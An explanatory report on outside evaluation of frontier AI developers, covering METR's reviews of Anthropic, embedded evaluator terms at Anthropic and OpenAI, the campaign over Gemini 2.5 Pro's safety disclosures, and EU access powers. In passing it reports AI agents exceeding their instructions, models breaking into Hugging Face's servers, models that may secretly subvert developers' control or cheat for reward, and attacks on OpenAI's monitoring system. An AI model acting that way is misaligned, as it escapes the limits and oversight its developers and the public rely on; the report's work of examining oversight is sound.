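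METR also found a gap in the argument that a model poses low risk because it cannot replace a junior researcher. Research could speed up enormously without being fully automated if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also had not explained why AI research should become dangerous to automate before, say, biology.

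METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. It based this agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use does not exist for a model that a company uses only internally, and by August Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covered unreleased models.

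### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. The corrections were to make clear that one employee had never answered the key question and to add the word "modest" to the description of the tool improvements. METR dropped two criticisms from the updated version on that basis, but recommended that readers use the original version.

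These corrections fixed the description of the survey but did not make the survey itself any stronger. Anthropic made a more substantial change in August, when it revised its threshold for automated AI research. The new report compared the overall speed-up from AI with a factor of two, which comes much closer to addressing the danger METR had accused Anthropic of missing. Anthropic may have had reasons for the change other than METR's criticism, since by then AI was visibly speeding up its work.

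Throughout the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not veto them.

Progress towards that was uneven. To assess Mythos 5.1, the model that Anthropic did not submit to UK AISI, METR had 10 business days of API access, scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR (2026) published its assessment on 1 September and disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review five days after the October announcement, but they had still worked under the old terms, with only Anthropic's internal report to work from. They expected different terms in future.

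Anthropic's management chose to commission these reviews. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in its governance, can also request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report. A review requested by the trust would depend less on the goodwill of the managers whose decisions were being examined.

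### The October 2026 terms

Anthropic widened METR's access at a time of public alarm. Сизов (2026) notes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that since late August a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

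In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord's pledge is much looser than Amodei's, since a company could meet it by hiring a consultancy or by giving a nonprofit access for a few weeks.

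Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained the new arrangement on 15 October. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would show evaluators the material and let them report on it. The main terms for METR are:

- Six METR staff use internal tools at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.
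- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.
- METR can describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

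The last term gives METR some leverage, because Anthropic would have to answer publicly for any cut that METR called unjustified.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. Two days before the announcement, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarised a Reuters investigation that found both companies had sought control over what auditors could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators. It therefore presumably agreed to the release of any report by one of them, whereas METR can publish a report that Anthropic dislikes.

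METR takes no payment, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. In a pooled scheme, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the evaluators, so an evaluator would not lose its income by displeasing one company. Accenture is large enough to survive losing this contract, but it also sells services built on Claude, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

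Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders can't repeat a test that depends on a company's private records, so an evaluator working inside a company has to earn more trust than one whose tests anybody can rerun.

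### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's next major report on Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). About nine of those eleven weeks came before the October announcement.

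METR worked from records and interviews. Anthropic supplied training metrics, data on computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. In 2024, by contrast, the testers of o1 had access to the model but few internal documents.

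Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

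METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run.

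The clearest benefit of METR's access was being able to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private view. In its public August report, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

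The distinction mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when its safety argument has to change. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in her own newsletter, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. An outsider with only the public report could not have made the comparison with the private figures.

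### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed at the top of its assessment. A table later in the assessment lists the important evidence and shows which of it METR could discuss. The table and notes in the text are meant to account for every redaction that mattered to the conclusions, though METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

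Such a table at least lets a reader see where the public evidence stops. The published part includes the benchmark trend, the staff polls and the dates on which models became available to most employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redacted part includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the things that might stop research from getting faster. A legislator deciding whether to act now or wait would want that analysis more than the estimate of current speed, because it bears on whether research will keep accelerating.

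Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. The reason is not purely commercial, because if fast progress is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up would add to the danger. Amodei had also just called on the industry to slow down. But the reason is convenient for Anthropic, since almost any detailed evidence that AI speeds up research might help a rival do the same.

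METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it, although a year earlier it had judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. It said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The loss is therefore worse than if the evidence had pointed clearly one way, because other experts who saw it might have reached a different conclusion from METR's.

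These redactions are hard to reconcile with the narrow categories that Anthropic had promised three weeks earlier. Customer data and legal advice have little to do with how fast models improve, and details of model architecture probably account for only some of the cuts. The older terms probably still applied, because METR wrote that for this assessment Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", a far broader right than the one announced in October. If the October terms did apply, the categories were not narrow in practice. Readers can check which right METR describes in its next report on Anthropic.

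The opening sentence of AP (2026) reported, without METR's caveats, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had limited its claim to well-specified tasks and given a wide range. Campaigners who quote the figure should include both caveats, because Anthropic could easily use them to dispute a bare "twice as fast".

Campaigners can also quote METR's statement that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence to support a demand to see it. METR can tell Congress that the evidence exists but cannot hand it over. Mowshowitz endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee can compel a company to produce documents and can examine them in private, which would address the concern about helping rivals.

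### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because its staff are too close to the people they assess, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would normally be barred from auditing people they had lived with or dated, and argues that by that standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

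Under its conflict of interest policy, METR tries to reduce conflicts and discloses those that remain. Disclosure warns readers but does not make a reviewer less lenient toward a friend. The risk of leniency is greatest where METR has to use its judgment, for example in deciding which redactions matter enough to mention.

METR's published record is a better reply. METR found that Anthropic had misreported a survey and had not adequately supported a conclusion. It also told the public that the company had removed most of the best evidence, which an evaluator eager to please would have said more gently. However, METR has so far agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk of catastrophe was low. A harder test would come if it disagreed on that point, perhaps just before an expensive launch.

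The complaint about staffing has some merit too. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining a company whose own experts could not agree on the answer. METR can afford to grow, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Hiring will be harder, because the people best qualified to assess a leading AI company often work at one or have friends who do. A rule that excluded them would reduce METR's conflicts of interest but also its expertise.

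SE Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, since nothing in METR's record or policies would prevent it. METR's best answer is that it aims to give the public visibility and early warnings, which is a more modest job than controlling a company. Expelling evaluators it had invited in so publicly would also embarrass Anthropic, though a company facing a damaging finding might accept that.

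### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic have compared embedded evaluators with the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. In their daily work, both groups read internal records, question staff and learn how the company operates between crises. But American banks must admit their examiners, who can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a federal crime. Regulators can then order the bank to stop a practice, fine it, remove its executives or end its deposit insurance.

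METR, CAISI and UK AISI have none of these powers. If Anthropic refuses to hand over a record or ignores a recommendation, METR can publish that fact.

Funding also differs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees paid by the banks it examines. The fees do little harm to its independence because they are compulsory, so a bank cannot stop paying when it dislikes a finding. Anthropic, by contrast, can stop paying Accenture or stop giving METR free usage.

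METR is freer to publish its findings than bank examiners are. American law keeps examiners' findings confidential, and even the bank may not reveal them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, but the public learned this only from a Federal Reserve review afterwards. The supervisors had legal powers and did not use them in time, while depositors who might have acted on the findings never saw them. METR can publish a warning but cannot act on it, so Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power and understates its openness.

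### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI named its first assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also found the programme much more restrictive than promised. He thought the agreements plausibly satisfied the White House accord, which again suggests that the accord requires little.

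OpenAI gives each assessor the access it considers necessary for the task, which can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it assesses | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in narrow categories, no veto |
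| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Redactions of confidential information, and limits on using staff conversations |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
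| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has the broadest task of the four. It is sending six people for four months to study whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

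Apollo's most unusual restriction is that it can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from system logs. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from offhand remarks that turn out to be wrong, but it also gives the company a say over the information that outsiders are least likely to get any other way.

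METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, the developer's software rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR can sample checkpoints from the run and read its monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess its monitoring again. METR lists an earlier exercise, published on 22 October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Delaying publication makes sense for findings like these, but it makes less sense for a finding that a model misbehaves if customers are already using the model by the time the finding is published.

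Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December 2026, with access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. At least one is for internal use only. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

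The ban on publishing results about internal-only models, which are often a company's most capable, is the most serious limit in the four agreements. If Transluce found that one of these models deceived its testers, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can also bring it disputes over access or redactions. The committee can question management, unlike readers of a public report, but it is still part of OpenAI.

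Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its researchers will analyse the insides of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff find and fix problems, and it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's interest may reflect valuable expertise, but Goodfire's published findings deserve less weight than those of an evaluator whose main purpose is to inform the public.

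## The 2025 campaign over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Anthropic and OpenAI announced which outsiders they had given pre-release access to their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not say until late August whether any government had tested it. Campaigners in Britain, where the company's AI division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters, pressed for an answer with a protest and an open letter, while members of Parliament put written questions to ministers.

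### What Google had promised in Seoul

The campaign relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that the British and South Korean governments announced around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google was one of the first 16 companies to sign. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Two of the agreement's eight numbered paragraphs deal with outside testers.

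Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators, their home governments or other bodies those governments choose. A company can therefore decide that no outside evaluation is appropriate. The text defines a home government as that of the country where the company is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. Google could leave out UK AISI without breaking paragraph I.

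Paragraph VIII is stricter and requires companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks. The agreement lets companies withhold commercially sensitive information from the public only under paragraphs I to VI. A company that lets no outsiders test its models can still comply with paragraph VIII by saying so.

### A release without a safety document

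Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the company's equivalent of a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) added that the spokesperson had not answered questions about whether the UK or US institute had evaluated the model. Google had given UK AISI access to earlier generations of Gemini.

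On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a different reason for the missing card. She said the model was an "experimental" release and that Google would publish the card when it launched the production version. But TIME pointed out that a few days earlier Google had offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published a short model card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Fortune, saw two possible explanations for the delay and the missing results: Google had not finished its safety tests, or it had finished them and was withholding the results until the full release. Doshi's account fits the second, at least for Google's own tests.

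A longer version published on 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them. The next update, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), stated that both Google staff and outside testers had checked whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that it was reporting "solely on internal evaluations". Leaving out the outside testers' findings mattered most for chemical weapons, because those testers had covered chemistry and Google had not asked experts to judge the model's answers to open-ended chemical questions.

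The card also describes "assurance evaluations," in which people outside the model's development team "independently assess" safety decisions. These evaluations were part of Google's internal testing, though a hurried reader could think the evaluators came from outside the company.

### The protest and the open letter

PauseAI, an activist group that wants a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. It was the group's biggest protest yet, according to its *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025). PauseAI wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model and give the exact dates of the testing.

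PauseAI's online invitation to the protest misstated the Seoul text, claiming that Google had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". On its website, the group correctly says that Google promised to consider such evaluators' results, as appropriate. The difference matters because a company can easily dismiss a campaign that accuses it of breaking a promise it never made.

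PauseAI was more careful in its open letter of 29 August to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) quotes the words "as appropriate" and bases its main accusation on paragraph VIII. PauseAI's background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, makes the same distinction, arguing that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I and "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII.

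The second accusation is stronger because Google had declined to answer a direct question that paragraph VIII required it to answer. Its best defence is that the paragraph sets no deadline, but an explanation five months after release is of little use to people deciding whether to trust the model. Google could also have pointed out that some competitors disclosed less, since xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, its July model. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's UK director, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was nearby.

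The press reported 60 signatories, and PauseAI now lists 63, whom it calls parliamentarians from across the UK. Fourteen sit in the House of Commons and 22, including two bishops, in the House of Lords. The other 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Those 27 lend the letter support but cannot put questions to the UK ministers responsible for the institute.

### What Google disclosed in August

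On the day of the letter, Google gave TIME and Fortune the same statement, which said that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" as part of its development process, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quoted the statement without saying when the checks took place, so Fortune's readers could reasonably have concluded that the institute had tested the model before release.

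Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. It had shared it with outside experts too, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, though TIME did not report when. Google's account of the timing is credible because it made the company look worse, but it does not establish whether UK AISI received the model a day or four months after the release, or how long it had for testing.

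Google had described some of its terms for testers in a company survey and a technical report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises them:

- Google paid the testers and did not name them.
- They could use the model through an API with its safety filters off, but had no deeper access.
- At least one tester had continuous access for more than three weeks before deployment, longer than any tester had with OpenAI's GPT-5.
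- Google's own experts rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports.

The model version Google named in this account is dated 6 May, six weeks after Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public. Google therefore appears to have counted some tests as "pre-deployment" even though the public could already use an earlier version. This is why PauseAI's demand for a definition of deployment was important.

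The table shows who disclosed the main facts.

| Fact | Who disclosed it | Confirmation from UK AISI or an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Google published no model card at release | Press and campaigners, and anyone could check | Not needed |
| Google tested the model internally before release | Google, to Fortune | None known |
| UK AISI got the model only after release | Google, to TIME | None known |
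| Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had access | Google, to TIME | None known |
| Google paid its testers and wrote the reports | Google, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute | None known |

Campaigners and journalists showed that the document was missing and pressed Google until it answered, but almost everything the public knows about the outside testing comes from Google.

### Why UK AISI's publications did not help

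UK AISI was the obvious body to check Google's account with, but its publications could not show whether it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, after release or not at all. Its list of publications has no entry for a Google model, and the list covers only a minority of its tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results across many models and does not show which company gave access to which model, or when. Ministers' statements are also too general to show this. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, reproduces an answer that the institute had tested models from companies including Google DeepMind. This confirms that the institute had tested at least one Google model, but not which one or when.

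In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute access to their latest models before release, as Google had with its next model, Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models it is testing or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that the institute aims to publish results where possible.

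The policy protects companies' launch plans, but those plans no longer need protection once the model is public. By August 2025, disclosing when UK AISI first received Gemini 2.5 Pro could hardly have helped a competitor or an attacker.

### What campaigners can do with each kind of recipient

Campaigners can try to influence a government institute through elected politicians. The easiest method is a written question, and ministers answered the two about Google and the Seoul commitments within eight days. One question asked the technology secretary to hold discussions with Google about its compliance, and the other asked for his assessment of that compliance. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records that Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, gave the same reply to both. She said the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements, the institute was in discussions with all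 major developers, and the government welcomed Google's new safety framework. She did not mention the missing model card.

Both questions asked for an opinion, which made them easy to avoid. A better question would have asked on what date the AI Security Institute first had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister might have refused to answer, as Narayan later did, but the refusal would have been on the public record. Any answer would have had to be accurate, because a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is expected to resign.

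A select committee can go further because it can ask follow-up questions. In September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan to ask how confident the government was in developers' testing before release and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She gave him two weeks to reply and planned to publish his response. A committee can also invite the institute's director and a company's executives to give evidence in public, though Parliament has little power to punish a witness who refuses.

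Campaigners can also request records, and officials can release a date of access more easily than a test result. Pressure on ministers works best when they want the same thing as the campaigners. Narayan lobbied the White House in 2026 to restore the institute's access because losing it hurt the government. Ministers have less reason to demand that Google disclose its testing arrangements, since the institute depends on Google's goodwill for access to the company's next model.

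These methods do not work on an independent evaluator, which does not report to a minister and is not required to answer records requests. Campaigners can instead use what the evaluator publishes. METR's 2026 four-company report named Google, covered models Google was using internally, and included a redaction statement. A campaigner could quote it to a Google executive without relying on the company's own summary.

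An evaluator can also publicly refuse to endorse a company's work. Apollo Research publicly declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6, and METR publicly disputed the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports. A refusal embarrasses a company most when the company has been using the evaluator's name to reassure people. Google had named no testers in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, so no evaluator had a public endorsement to withdraw.

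After Google named three of the evaluators in August, a campaigner could have written to Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to ask when each had received the model and whether its contract allowed it to publish. If an evaluator had replied that it could not discuss its terms, the public would at least have known the terms were confidential. The campaigner could then have asked a member of Parliament to ask the minister for the same dates, and compared the answers with Google's.

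### What Google and the British government did next

Google behaved differently when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. In its launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the company said it had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others. It also held back a more powerful mode, Deep Think, to give safety testers more time.

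The same month, Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which, unlike the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, summarises what outside testers found. They concluded that the model might save trained users time on chemical and biological weapons but gave others little help. They rated its potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear weapons "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels.

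Google wrote these summaries and did not say which tester found what. The testers had worked on an earlier version of the model, which Google described as similar to the final one. Google concluded that the testers' results "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing risk, but outsiders could not check that judgement without the testers' own reports.

The campaign may have influenced these changes, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models before the campaign, so the institute's early access to Gemini 3 may have been a return to Google's usual practice. The campaign is more likely to have influenced Google's decision to name testers, because Google first named them in reply to questions about the letter.

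In December 2025, Google DeepMind and UK AISI signed a memorandum on research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists shared access to models, data and ideas, joint publications, and research on monitoring a model's reasoning. The post does not set a minimum period for testing before release. In February 2026, Baroness Lloyd, a government minister in the Lords, said in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that Google DeepMind would give the institute "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. She did not say whether that meant access before release.

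Google's later policies do not commit it to more. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves it as much discretion as the Seoul text. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations, which run inside a sealed part of Google's cloud so that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and Google cannot see the test questions. This arrangement doesn't tell the public who is testing a model or when.

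The British government never said publicly whether Google had broken its commitments, and its position on compulsory testing became vaguer. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Clark promised AI legislation in July 2025 when asked about mandatory testing before release. It also records that Narayan answered a similar question in October by describing the institute's voluntary work with developers, without mentioning legislation.

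### Three demands compared

A campaigner who wants better outside testing could ask a company to give access to UK AISI, give access to a named nonprofit, or publish who had access, when and on what terms. The table shows how a company could claim to have met each demand while changing very little.

| Demand | Compliance on paper only | Who could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Give UK AISI access | Share the model a day before launch, or share a weak early version | UK AISI, but the government does not comment on access |
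| Give a named nonprofit access | Allow a few days of testing under a contract that bans publication | The nonprofit, if its contract lets it speak |
| Publish who had access, when and on what terms | Publish names without dates or terms | Any reader, because the gaps are visible |

The first demand is the easiest to appear to meet. Google's August statement that UK AISI had checked its models was true, but the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release. If Google had not told TIME about the timing, nobody outside the company and the government could have corrected the impression that the check came before release. A company may also be unable to meet the demand, as when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 to keep new models from the institute.

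The second demand is harder to meet in name only, provided the campaigners choose the nonprofit. METR usually reports what access it had and warns readers when it had too little time, so a token arrangement would probably become public. If the company chose the evaluator, it could pick one with a stricter contract or less reputation to lose. The demand should therefore include the right to publish, with a redaction statement. Campaigners should also check the evaluator's legal status, since Apollo Research, the best known of the testers Google named, is no longer a nonprofit.

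The third demand gives nobody access, since a company could meet it by announcing that no outsider had tested its model. But that admission would be damaging, and a false statement would be risky because the testers, their staff and officials would know it was false. Disclosure also makes the other two demands easier to enforce, since a campaigner cannot object to a one-day test without knowing that it lasted one day.

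PauseAI's letter came close to this third demand, asking for the testers' names and the exact dates but not the terms of access. An adequate entry for a model might state, for example, that UK AISI had the final version from 3 to 28 November, with its safeguards off, and could publish its findings without the company's approval. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google described some of the terms but did not name the testers until August. For Gemini 3, it named testers but gave no dates or terms.

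## Access required by law in the European Union and Illinois

Google could decide which outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when, because the Seoul commitments were voluntary. Laws in the European Union and Illinois now limit that freedom. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to a model. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires large developers to hire private auditors every year from 2028.

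### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because those models may pose "systemic risks", meaning harm on a large scale, for example through cyberattacks or loss of control. Four texts on the Commission's website set out its powers over these companies: *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. The Commission, working through the AI Office, can:

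- request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance
- evaluate a model, using its own staff or independent experts it appoints
- ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall it
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million. The Commission can impose a fine for refusing access alone, without showing that the model was dangerous. But it can evaluate a model only if the company's documents are insufficient to judge compliance or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

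*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, allows the European Commission to demand a model's weights, its source code, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. On paper, these powers go further than any voluntary arrangement a developer has made public.

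A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the choice. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, which gained much of their experience under agreements with those companies, but it does not automatically exclude them.

It is less clear whether these powers apply before a model's release. The act does not cover research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). On that reading, Europe's right of access starts only when the model goes on the market, by which time UK AISI has sometimes already finished testing. But the August rules also let the Commission act urgently to keep a model off the market if it finds an apparent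 infringement, which would be hard to do without first learning something about the model.

### Requests since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission did not name them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

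In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, "external evaluation" and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers disagreed about whether the act covers those incidents. The exemption for testing would help the companies mainly if the models involved were not yet on sale.

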